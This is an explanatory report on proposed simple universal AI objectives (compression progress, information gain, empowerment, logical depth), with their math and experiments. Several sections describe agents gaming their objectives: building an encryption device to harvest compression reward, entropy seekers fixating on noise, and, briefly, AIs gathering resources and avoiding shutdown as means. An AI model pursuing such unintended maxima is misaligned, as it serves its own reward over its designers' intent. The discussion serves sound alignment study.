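# Curiosity, empowerment and complexity proposed as simple universal AI objectives

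## What a compact objective is, and why its length might matter

A compact objective is a final goal that fits into one short formula or sentence and that its proposers intend for any agent in any environment. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Since about 1990, researchers in machine learning, physics and philosophy have suggested several candidates: finding ever better explanations of past data, gaining information, keeping control over the future, keeping many futures open, and producing complex structures. None of these goals refers to pleasure or lists the things people care about. Their proposers hope that one formula could replace such a list.

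Part of the motive is practical. In their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that engineers had to design a new measure of success for every system and task. They looked instead for a "local and universal utility function" that would work for any species. They argued that a bacterium that finds sugar, a chimpanzee that gains rank and a person who gains money all end up with more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where the number of moves available to a player roughly indicates how good the position is.

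Others wanted a compact objective to do more than save engineers work. Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, sought a standard of value that humans, organizations, robots, software or extraterrestrials could adopt. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, is about what abstract function one could give an all-powerful machine so that human history would continue. Saving engineers work, founding an ethics and keeping humanity alive are different goals, and a formula that serves one well may be useless for the others.

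### Agents and their goals

In AI theory, an agent is a system that repeatedly acts on an environment and receives inputs from it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter splits each input into an observation and a numerical reward, and gives the agent the task of maximizing the sum of future rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for the ones the agent prefers. Adding up rewards is one of many ways to build a utility function.

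A chess program has both a utility function and a policy. The utility function might give 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, while the policy is whatever method the program uses to choose moves. Two programs with the same utility function can play quite differently. A compact objective specifies only the utility function, so it determines what the agent aims for, but not how it pursues that aim or how well it succeeds.

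In most applications the reward comes from outside, from a game score or a human teacher. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own data, model or abilities. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps improving a program that compresses the stored data. Whenever the improved program needs fewer bits for the old data, the agent receives a reward proportional to the bits saved. A learning algorithm then chooses actions that should bring more of this reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent that receives no outside reward and whose only goal is to explore its world.

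### Training bonus, means and final goal

The same quantity can play three roles, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

When a compact objective is used as a training bonus, it helps an agent learn some other task, which remains the designer's goal. Suppose a robot in a maze earns a reward only at the exit. Until it reaches the exit by chance, it has no reward to learn from, so the designer adds a small bonus for seeing or controlling new things. Schmidhuber defends curiosity partly on this ground. He concedes that a sufficiently powerful learner would discover the value of exploring by itself, but argues that building in the drive from the start saves computation when outside rewards are rare. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) uses control over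 the environment for the same purpose.

A quantity can also be a useful means to almost any goal. The physicist Max Tegmark, crediting Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, argues that whatever an AI's goal, it has reason to acquire resources, avoid destruction, improve its software and learn how the world works (Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*). Even an AI built to cure a disease would look curious and eager to gain options, so watching an agent explore or gather resources reveals little about its final goal. Nor is something necessarily worth having for its own sake because it is useful for nearly every purpose, as money is.

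When the quantity is a final goal, the agent pursues it for its own sake. Once in a strong position, an agent that collects options as a means to another goal will eventually give some up to achieve that goal, but an agent whose final goal is to have open options will give one up only to gain more. This report assesses the quantity only as a final goal. That a bonus speeds up learning, or that animals behave as if they followed some drive, is weak evidence about what a powerful agent should ultimately pursue.

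Many of the founding papers claimed less than this. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, offered a physical model of adaptive behavior, and Klyubin and colleagues offered a drive that helps creatures survive and so speeds up evolution. Schmidhuber's position is less clear. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, postulated that intelligent agents "function or should function" in the way he described, which both describes and recommends. Critics later remembered his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, as proposing a utility function for an AI. The magazine The New Atlantis (2009) blogged the talk live. Its posts covered compression, music, art and jokes and mentioned no such proposal, though live notes can easily miss a remark.

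### Entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity

The proposals borrow their measuring units from information theory and the theory of computation.

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is the number of bits that one needs, on average, to specify which of several outcomes occurred. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. When all outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to the logarithm of their number, as *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes, so eight equally likely outcomes give 3 bits.

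Information gain is a drop in entropy, which measures uncertainty. A detective with four equally likely suspects has 2 bits of uncertainty. Evidence that clears two of them leaves 1 bit, so the detective has gained 1 bit of information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an artificial agent's information gain as the entropy of its beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) made information gain an agent's entire goal.

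Mutual information is the average number of bits of information that one variable carries about another. Suppose someone sets a lamp's switch to on or off at random, with equal chance. If the lamp always matches the switch, its state carries 1 bit about the switch. If the wire is cut, it carries 0 bits, and if the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of using the switch could produce. A working switch has a capacity of 1 bit even if nobody touches it. Empowerment, introduced by Klyubin and colleagues, is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations. It therefore measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it. An agent whose actions change nothing has zero empowerment, and one that can bring about any of N distinguishable states at will has log₂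 N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object, written as a string of zeros and ones, whereas entropy and mutual information apply to probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million zeros have a very short program, in effect "print 0 a million times". A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, so its complexity is about a million bits. The exact figure depends on the choice of computer. A more serious difficulty is that, as Schmidhuber points out, no general method finds the shortest program for arbitrary data, so an agent has to use the best compression it has found so far.

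Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of what people mean when they call a cell or a symphony complex, because random strings score highest. Vidal and Delahaye reject it for this reason and turn to logical depth, which the computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed in 1988. A string's logical depth is roughly how long the shortest program that produces it takes to run. It is small for a million zeros and for random noise, but large for the first million digits of π, which a short program takes a long time to produce.

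### What "simple" can mean

People who call these objectives simple may mean that the formula is short, that the full specification is short, or that the goal is easy to instill in a trained system. An objective can be simple in one of these ways but not in the others.

The gap between a formula and its full specification is plain in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, a sequel to the LessWrong proposal. Its objective is

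g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

where u is a description of the universe, h is a description of humanity at the moment someone sets the objective, D(u) is the logical depth of u, and D(u/h) is the depth that remains for a computer that already has h. The formula takes up less than a line. But somebody has to supply h, and a description of humanity is not a short document. The original post concedes further gaps: a precision parameter, a way of representing the state of the universe, and the fact that no program can compute logical depth exactly.

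Other proposals have similar but smaller gaps. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized agents, knowledge is an objective quantity only "up to a choice of model class and prior". The model class is the set of hypotheses the agent can entertain, and the prior is how strongly it believes each one at the start. Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors and on how far ahead one looks. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning the page of a book with the left hand or the right. These count as one action for an agent that senses only which page is open, but as two for an agent that also feels its hands, so the number of bits differs. A full specification has to settle all these choices, and it is an open question whether it would still be shorter than a specification of human values.

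How easily training instills a goal is a separate question from how short the goal is. Tegmark's example is natural selection, which in effect optimized humans for the simple goal of passing on their genes. It produced a collection of rough preferences, such as a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food, that served this goal fairly well in ancestral conditions. People now use contraceptives and drink diet soda, which satisfy those preferences without serving the goal. Selection on a short criterion therefore produced creatures with long, untidy goals. The example shows that a short training criterion does not guarantee a short goal in the resulting system, but it is an analogy rather than an experiment on neural networks, so it cannot show how often training would turn out this way. A goal that takes pages to describe might also be easy to instill if the training data contain many examples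 of it.

A short goal may be easier to get right than a list of human values, because it gives its designers fewer places to make a mistake. It may also be easier to copy, check and agree on, which could help an agent with that goal compete.

Both advantages depend more on the full specification than on the formula. Two parties who agree to "maximize information gain" but use different priors have agreed only on the wording, and their machines may act quite differently. A precise definition also doesn't make a goal good. Tegmark lists several quantities that physics could probably define exactly, including causal entropy, the ability to predict the future and the computing capacity of the universe, and finds no reason to think that maximizing any of them would keep humanity alive.

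### The main proposals

The best-known compact objective, maximizing pleasure or pleasure minus pain, is much older than these proposals. It also fits in a sentence and leaves a great deal to specify, including which beings feel pleasure and how to compare one feeling with another. Its defenders have to find a way to measure pleasure, but most people already think it is good. The newer proposals start from quantities that can be defined mathematically, and their defenders still have to show that these are good.

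One of these proposals includes people in its objective. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains AI assistants to increase the influence a person's actions have on the future, without guessing what the person wants. The table compares this proposal with the others. Its last column shows whether proponents recommended a quantity as worth pursuing or used it to describe or drive behavior.

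| Quantity maximized | First formal statement | Offered as a value, or only as a drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Compression progress: bits saved when a better model re-encodes old data | Schmidhuber, in a line of work that he dates from 1990 | Partly as a value: Schmidhuber says agents do or should work this way |
| Information gain: reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true | Orseau (2011) for knowledge-seeking agents in general; Orseau and colleagues (2013) for the version based on information gain | As the sole goal of an idealized learner, not as an ethical standard |
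| Empowerment: capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations | Klyubin and colleagues (2005) | As a drive that aids survival |
| Human empowerment: a similar quantity, measured for people | Later adaptations of empowerment, among them *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | As the aim of an assistant acting on a person's behalf |
| Causal path entropy: entropy of the paths a system could take within a fixed time | Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) | As a model of behavior; Tegmark lists it as a definable goal without endorsing it |
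| Logical depth: running time of the shortest programs for an object | Bennett (1988) | As a value: Vidal and Delahaye for ethics in general, and *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* for a powerful machine |

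## Compression progress: rewarding better explanations of past data

Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal is based on the idea that explaining data means compressing it. Someone who has recorded thousands of positions of falling apples can discard most of the figures after learning the law of gravity, because the law and a few starting values are enough to recalculate them. The agent is rewarded when its stored records shrink in this way.

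### How the reward works

The agent in *Driven by Compression Progress* stores its whole history, improves its compressor, receives a reward equal to the number of bits this saves, and picks actions that should bring more reward. Schmidhuber thinks storing everything is realistic. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a film at reasonable resolution.

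The compressor might be a neural network that learns to predict some parts of the history from others. The better the network predicts an event, the shorter the code needed to store it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses rewards to learn what actions to take, picks the agent's actions. The agent therefore chooses its own data, much as a scientist chooses experiments.

Write h(≤t) for the history up to time t, p(t) for the compressor in use at that time, and C(p, h) for the number of bits that compressor p needs for history h. The reward is

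r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Both terms use the same history. If the agent instead compared the compressed size of an earlier history with that of a later, longer one, it would confuse what it had learned with how much new data had come in. Because the reward is a plain difference, an agent also gains nothing by spoiling its compressor and then repairing it, since it loses in the first step what it gains in the second. Schmidhuber gives two definitions of C. The first is the length of the program that reproduces the history. The second adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so halving the running time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. With no outside reward, the agent maximizes the expected undiscounted sum of r from now until its death.

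When one adds up the rewards over a lifetime, most of the terms cancel. Apart from a small starting term, what remains is

lifetime reward = bits the data cost on arrival − bits the whole history costs at the end.

When new data arrive, the current compressor needs some number of extra bits to encode them, and the agent is rewarded for how much later learning reduces that number. An agent that sits in a dark room can soon predict every observation, so its data need almost no extra bits and leave nothing to save. In front of a screen of white noise, a million bits of data need a million bits on arrival and still need a million at the end, because noise has no pattern to find. The agent gets no reward in either room. It is rewarded only for data that look random at first and later turn out to be regular. Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, which would have kept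 an agent in front of the noise. In 1991 he changed the reward to improvement.

The sum also has an upper limit. As long as the compressor can store data uncompressed, each bit of input takes at most about one bit to store when it arrives. The agent therefore cannot earn more than about one bit of reward per bit of input. At Schmidhuber's rate, the limit for a human lifetime of 3 billion seconds is about 300 trillion bits.

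### Science, art and jokes

Science fits the theory most easily. Newton's law of gravity is short and saves many bits in encoding records of falling objects. Einstein's general relativity saves more by explaining the cases where Newton's predictions were slightly off. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving of this kind.

In art, Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer if it takes few bits to encode given what the observer already knows, and it is interesting while the number of bits is still falling. A listener therefore avoids both a song that has just played ten times and music so strange that no pattern emerges. Schmidhuber supposes that Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music has a smaller audience than pop songs because its patterns are harder to find, and he notes that people who have studied its principles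 tend to like it more.

Jokes work the same way on a smaller scale. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* uses the example of a joke that the "Four Big F's" drive all organisms: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects a fourth word beginning with F needs extra bits to encode "mating". Some of those bits become unnecessary a moment later, when the reader connects "mating" with the unsaid word, and on this theory the fun of the joke is that saving.

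These accounts fit the examples, but Schmidhuber chose the examples, and nobody measured how many bits were saved in them. He describes his evidence on human behavior as largely anecdotal and proposes an experiment in which people would try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and report how rewarding it felt. This would test whether the feeling peaks when their predictions improve fastest. Even without an experiment, it seems doubtful that people enjoy a discovery more when it saves more bits. Few people would say that an accountant who finds the rule behind a long column of figures has more fun than someone who gets a joke, though the accountant saves far more bits.

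The blogger who covered Schmidhuber's 2009 talk for The New Atlantis used a Jackson Pollock painting to object to his account of art. The blogger argued that fractals may underlie the painting, but people enjoy the painting, not the short equations. Schmidhuber could reply that the pleasure lies in finding the pattern, and that people need the painting to find it. That reply doesn't explain why some people go back to the same painting for years, long after they have stopped learning anything from it.

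Even if the theory were right about people, it would only describe what human curiosity leads to among the things humans come across. A machine that maximizes the sum can search beyond those things.

### The encryption objection

The best-known objection came from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 October 2009. The story comes mainly from his own 2016 talk at Stanford, and a transcript appears in *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. In his account, Schmidhuber presented better compression of environmental data as the only utility function an AI would need, and said it would lead to science and art. Yudkowsky says he replied during the question period that science and art would score far lower than a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key.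 He does not report Schmidhuber's answer.

Yudkowsky told this story seven years after the event, with some mockery, and the phrase "one true utility function" is his. The live notes in The New Atlantis mention neither a proposed utility function nor the exchange with Yudkowsky. A later roundup in The New Atlantis found the talk lively but "mostly bunk". An attendee writing for Discover probably liked it best of all the talks and was still thinking about its arguments on novelty and patterns. Schmidhuber lists it as a talk on creativity theory, art, science and humor. In his main paper of the period, he adds the curiosity reward to an external reward and remarks that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that others give them. He may well have gone further on stage, but the paper does not recommend compression progress as the only goal of a powerful AI.

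An early written source for the argument is *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010). Looks credits Steve Rayhawk with a 2009 version that uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long stream of random-looking bits. Looks also thanks Schmidhuber for discussion. Readers can check the objection against Schmidhuber's formula, regardless of what he said at the Summit.

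Suppose a device picks a 256-bit key at random, encrypts a billion zeros with it and shows the result on a screen. Without the key, the stream looks like a billion coin tosses. Trying every key could take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, which no computer could ever make, so the agent's compressor has to store all billion bits. Then the device shows the key. The compressor can now replace the stream with an instruction to encrypt a billion zeros under that key. The key takes 256 bits and the program for the cipher perhaps 20,000, so the agent saves more than 999.9 million bits.

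At Schmidhuber's rate of 100,000 bits per second, one round takes a little under three hours. The next round uses a new key and yields slightly more reward because the agent already has the program for the cipher. About 300,000 rounds would fill a human lifetime and yield almost the maximum of one bit of reward per bit of input, so no other use of the time could yield noticeably more.

Discovering a physical law could yield far less reward. Suppose, for illustration, that astronomers have recorded 10,000 positions of a planet at 40 bits each, or 400,000 bits in total. A law of motion predicts every position except for the measurement error, which takes 10 bits per position. The law then saves 300,000 bits, minus its own length. The device yields more than three thousand times as much reward.

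A bigger archive would narrow that gap, but the astronomers are rewarded only once for discovering a law. After that, new positions already take few bits to store, so there is little left to save. To get more reward, the astronomers need another law, and the better the first law was, the less it leaves for the second to explain. Each new key brings the full reward because the old keys don't help in guessing it.

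An agent with this final goal would still do some science, including the engineering needed to build faster screens and larger memories, because its reward depends on how much data it can take in. It would also try to stay alive, since its reward accumulates until its death. But science would only be a means to watching more encrypted streams and receiving their keys. This outcome is an unintended maximum, meaning that it scores highest on the objective but is not what the proposer had in mind. Yudkowsky says in MIRI's transcript that when people try to imagine the maximum of a formula, they think of things they already like and overlook options that would strike them as ridiculous.

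### Possible repairs

A better compressor doesn't solve the problem, even if it recognizes the trick, because an agent can be certain that a key is coming and still not know which key. Until it learns the key, it needs a billion bits to encode the stream. Better foresight makes the problem worse, because the part of the agent that chooses actions can then predict the reward more reliably.

The saving disappears if computing time isn't counted. Looks points out that the agent could then store a short program that tries every key until one reproduces the beginning of the stream. This program compresses the stream before the device shows the key, so the key saves nothing. Schmidhuber's second definition of C instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the total. Trying all n-bit keys takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which adds about n + log₂ n bits, whereas storing the key takes n bits. For a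 256-bit key, these amounts are about 264 and 256 bits, so the reward falls from a billion bits to 8.

In theory, then, the original framework already contains a repair, but a real agent has to run a compressor to find out how well it works, and it could never finish searching through 10⁷⁷ keys. A designer could let the agent count programs it has not run, but the agent would then need some other assurance that they reproduce the data, and it would get more reward from devices for which it lacked that assurance. Looks notes that the principle was meant for agents that cannot search through all the seeds.

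Discounting future rewards works no better. A standard discount multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. This penalizes a research program that yields its reward after twenty years much more than a device that yields its reward this afternoon. The agent would ask for its keys sooner. A stream of 25,600 bits lasts about a quarter of a second at Schmidhuber's rate, and showing a new key after each stream would reduce the reward by only about 1 percent.

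Looks also discusses a different kind of discounting, hyperbolic discounting, in people. There is considerable evidence that humans and many animals value a reward r that is t steps away at about r/(1 + t). Someone who discounts this way will take 5 units today (worth 5) over 8 tomorrow (worth 4), but ten days in advance they prefer the 8, since 8/12 is more than 5/11. They therefore keep abandoning their own plans. Looks concludes that such people cannot reliably look at a painting in the order that would teach them the most, because they go for the quick rewards first. They will therefore prefer experiences that slow them down, such as a concert, where listeners cannot skip to the end. This may correct Schmidhuber's account of human taste, but it does not reduce the reward an AI would get from the device.

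A ban on self-made data would rule out the device, but also most of what Schmidhuber hoped for, because an agent that runs experiments, draws or composes tunes is making its own data. A narrower ban on hiding patterns would need a definition of hiding that still permits riddles and detective novels. Even then, the agent could collect other people's encrypted messages and steal the keys.

Limited storage doesn't prevent this either, because it caps the reward from each round but not the number of rounds. If the memory holds a billion bits, one encrypted stream fills it, and the key then frees almost all of that space for the next stream. Astronomical records would free less space, because the measurement errors still have to be stored after the law is discovered.

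Looks proposes fixing this by weighting the data, so that an agent is rewarded for compressing the knowledge in books or images of human faces but not for compressing a pseudorandom stream. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. Weighting prevents the simple version of the trick, but someone has to choose the weights, and that choice involves most of the judgment about what is worth knowing. A careless choice would also allow new tricks. For example, if compressing faces is rewarded, a device could show artificial faces generated entirely from a hidden seed.

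### Predicting progress before it happens

Another drawback of Schmidhuber's reward is that it arrives only after the agent has learned, but an agent choosing what to study next needs a forecast. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore define interestingness as the compression progress expected from further work on an object. They ask when past progress predicts future progress.

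The method is to find the shortest program that produces a given string of bits within a set running time. As the time limit increases, shorter programs become available, so the length of the shortest one falls in sudden drops with flat stretches between them. Each drop corresponds to a breakthrough. An observer who has followed the curve up to some point wants to know whether it will drop again.

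The best predictor of another drop is the stagnation length, s, the number of bits since the last one. The chance of another drop is roughly 2⁻ˢ, apart from a correction that depends much more weakly on the length of the string. Ten more bits of stagnation therefore cut the chance by a factor of about a thousand. The size and number of the earlier drops hardly matter. This suggests that a system with several problems to choose from should work on the one that yielded an insight most recently.

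How much progress to expect also depends on the prior over the strings that the world might contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors. The Length Prior favors short strings, as if the strings had been typed at random. The Algorithmic Prior favors strings with short programs, as if the programs had been typed at random instead. The Speed Prior also penalizes programs that run for a long time.

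Under the first two priors, the chance of further progress falls exponentially with stagnation, but the expected amount of progress differs greatly. Suppose the shortest description found so far is 100 bits longer than the point on the complexity scale that the observer has reached. A further drop in length would save about 2 bits on average under the Length Prior and about 50 under the Algorithmic Prior. The drop is also about 99 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior, so the expected progress is nearly 2,500 times as large. Under the Speed Prior, the expected progress is close to zero.

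These results have a serious limitation. The theory measures stagnation in bits of complexity and converts bits to running time using the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

To find out whether the pattern holds at realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program:

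| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Repeatedly delete the first two symbols of a string and add new ones at the end, according to a rule for the first symbol | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Update a row of on-off cells, each according to its own state and its two neighbors' | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Run a minimal programming language, here with seven instructions | About 2.3 billion |

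In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last progress grew, and recent progress was the most promising sign under the Algorithmic Prior. The Speed Prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. The three systems are very different, so their shared pattern is good evidence that it is not a quirk of one of them. However, the programs were tiny, and the strings came from a complete list rather than being chosen or made by an agent.

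*Position*, the paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, stresses that the link between past and future progress is "highly sensitive" to which objects the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect longer histories of progress to matter more for subjects such as biology or the weather, where one regularity tends to lead to another.

None of this answers the encryption objection. An agent that went only by the shape of the curve would ignore an encrypted stream whose key it had no prospect of getting, because the curve would stay flat, so it would be unlikely to fall for the trick by accident. But an agent that builds the device knows more than the curve shows, and if the device reveals a key every few minutes, the last breakthrough is always recent.

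Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new object most interesting when it allows a shorter description of what the system has already stored. A 256-bit key that shrinks a billion stored bits to almost nothing does this as well as any object could. They also want future systems to generate their own data and problems without human filtering, and a system with that freedom could build the device.

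## Knowledge-seeking agents: rewarding information gain

Schmidhuber's agent earns reward by storing old data in fewer bits, while a knowledge-seeking agent earns it by becoming more certain which description of the world is true. A knowledge-seeking agent that understands the encryption device is uncertain only about the 256-bit key, so it can learn at most 256 bits from a billion encrypted zeros and the key together. Schmidhuber's agent would earn almost a billion bits of reward from the same data.

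### Two ways to reward learning

Each of the agent's hypotheses assigns a probability to every observation the agent might make after any series of actions. The agent's prior gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν). After an observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. To predict an observation e, it averages over the hypotheses:

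ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

In 2011 Orseau defined an agent that seeks observations it considers improbable. One version receives a reward of −log₂ ξ(e) for observing e, where ξ(e) is the probability the agent assigned to e, so an event with a predicted probability of 1 in 8 gives a reward of 3 bits. Another version receives −ξ(e), which stays between −1 and 0 however rare the event is. The average of −log₂ ξ(e) is the entropy of the agent's predictions, hence the name entropy-seeking agent.

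Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's information-seeking agent of 2013 is indifferent to how improbable an observation is. Its reward depends on how much the observation changes the weights. It maximizes

expected gain = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [w(ν|e) / w(ν)],

where the second sum runs over the possible observations and w(ν|e) is the weight of ν after observing e. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, between the agent's new beliefs and its old ones. A derivation in *AIXIjs* shows that it equals the average drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs.

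The reduction in entropy and the divergence are equal only on average. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure of one of two hypotheses, and an unexpected observation leaves it 50 percent sure. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so a reward based on entropy reduction is −0.53 bits. A reward based on divergence is 0.74 bits, because the agent's beliefs have changed a lot.

In theory, an agent can have surprise as its only goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximizing agent, to any continuous utility function, and lists Orseau's entropy-seeking agents as one case this covers. Continuity means roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference to total utility. Without it, an agent may have no best policy, for example when waiting one more step always yields slightly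 more utility.

### Why noise attracts only the entropy seeker

An observation can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the world itself is random. The entropy of the agent's predictions is the sum of the two:

entropy of predictions = expected information gain + average noise.

Suppose an agent can open a box that contains a ball with probability one half, or look at a screen that shows one of 256 symbols at random. Opening the box yields 1 bit of entropy, all of which is information. Each symbol on the screen yields 8 bits of entropy but no information, because every hypothesis assigns the symbols the same probabilities. The information seeker therefore opens the box, while the entropy seeker keeps watching the screen because each new symbol is worth another 8 bits.

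*AIXIjs* demonstrates this effect. The agents move around a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, and next to their starting position is a tile that produces random observations. Both versions of the entropy seeker stay by the tile and stop exploring, while the information seeker explores normally.

In a world without randomness the noise term is zero, so the two agents should prefer the same actions, but Leike and Hutter (2015) found an exception in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Some hypotheses in the universal theory are programs that may stop, after which no further observation arrives. In their example, one action produces an observation with probability 0.1, and the observation reveals which of two hypotheses is true. The other action produces the same observation under both hypotheses, with probability 0.5. An entropy seeker that doesn't rescale its predictions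 to add up to 1 values the first action at 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5, so it picks the second and learns nothing, a problem that rescaling fixes.

Whether noise distracts an information-seeking agent depends on its hypotheses. If one of them is that the encryption device picks its keys at random, new keys soon stop helping the agent work out which hypothesis is true, and it loses interest in the device. If all its hypotheses are deterministic, each key is a separate fact about the world, and the agent can gain up to 256 bits per round for as long as the device runs.

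### The ceiling on what there is to learn

Suppose an agent considers 1,024 hypotheses equally likely, so its entropy is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The drops in entropy over its lifetime add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, because the intermediate terms cancel. Since entropy is never negative, the agent can expect to gain at most 10 bits in total. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, the agent gains all 10 bits in ten experiments. Noisy experiments take longer and don't raise this limit.

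Once the agent has nothing left to learn, every action is worth exactly zero. The information seeker in *AIXIjs* chooses at random among equally good actions, so it then wanders aimlessly. Its goal gives it no reason to use its knowledge or share it.

An agent with noisy instruments may never reach that point. If it is 99.99 percent sure which of two hypotheses is true, it still has about 0.0015 bits to gain. A scientist with other things to do would stop there. An agent with no other goal has no reason to stop, and it will build an enormous detector if that is the only way to gain the remaining fraction of a bit.

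Whether total information gain has a ceiling depends on the prior, not just on the number of hypotheses. An infinite list of hypotheses with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has an entropy of only 2 bits, but if the weights shrink slowly enough, the entropy is infinite. The total gain then has no limit, though an agent whose sensors can register N different observations still gains at most log₂ N bits on average from each one.

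Researchers have used priors with both finite and infinite entropy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give their agent a finite-entropy prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter give each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Up to a constant factor, these weights shrink no faster than those of any computable prior. Some computable priors have infinite entropy, so this one does too. Both priors include every computable environment, but only the finite-entropy prior limits how much information the agent can expect to gain in total. Whether the agent will eventually run out of things to learn therefore depends on the prior as well as the objective.

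The main experiments in *AIXIjs* show how much an agent's exploration depends on its hypotheses. The maze contained one dispenser, which gave a reward three times in four. The agents used one of two sets of hypotheses. In the location model, the maze was known and only the dispenser's position was uncertain. There were at most 100 possible positions, so the agent could gain no more than about 6.6 bits of information. In the tile model, each tile could separately be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

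| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −ξ(e) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −log₂ ξ(e) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the location model, the information seeker learned everything as soon as it found the dispenser, and then walked at random. Its score of 77.2 does not show a failure to seek information, because the unvisited tiles held nothing new. The entropy seekers stayed on the dispenser, the only source of randomness in the maze. With the tile model, each unvisited tile could still provide new information.

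These experiments were small and used a single maze. The entropy seekers collected more reward from the dispenser than an agent designed to maximize reward, though there is no theoretical reason to expect this. The thesis describes a software bug as a possible but unlikely cause and offers no better explanation.

### What the learning theorems guarantee

The main theorems concern asymptotic optimality, which means that the gap between the value of an agent's policy and the best value available from its current position approaches zero over time. Here the value is entropy or information, not an outside reward. According to Leike and Hutter, both knowledge seekers are asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. *AIXIjs* lists the same restriction for the entropy seeker, but says the information seeker's result also covers environments with randomness.

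Leike and Hutter add that the information seeker learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. An ordinary reward maximizer with a universal prior learns to predict the consequences of its own policy but may stay wrong about actions it never tries.

These guarantees are weaker than they sound. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. They also define optimality relative to what the agent can still learn from its current position, so an agent that has destroyed its only telescope still counts as optimal if it learns whatever it can without one. Finally, they don't ensure that the agent identifies the true hypothesis. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. A version with a later date always fits the evidence.

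No ordinary program can run these agents exactly with a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can reach a nearly optimal policy through a series of provisional answers that eventually stop changing, but the program cannot detect when this has happened.

### The delusion box

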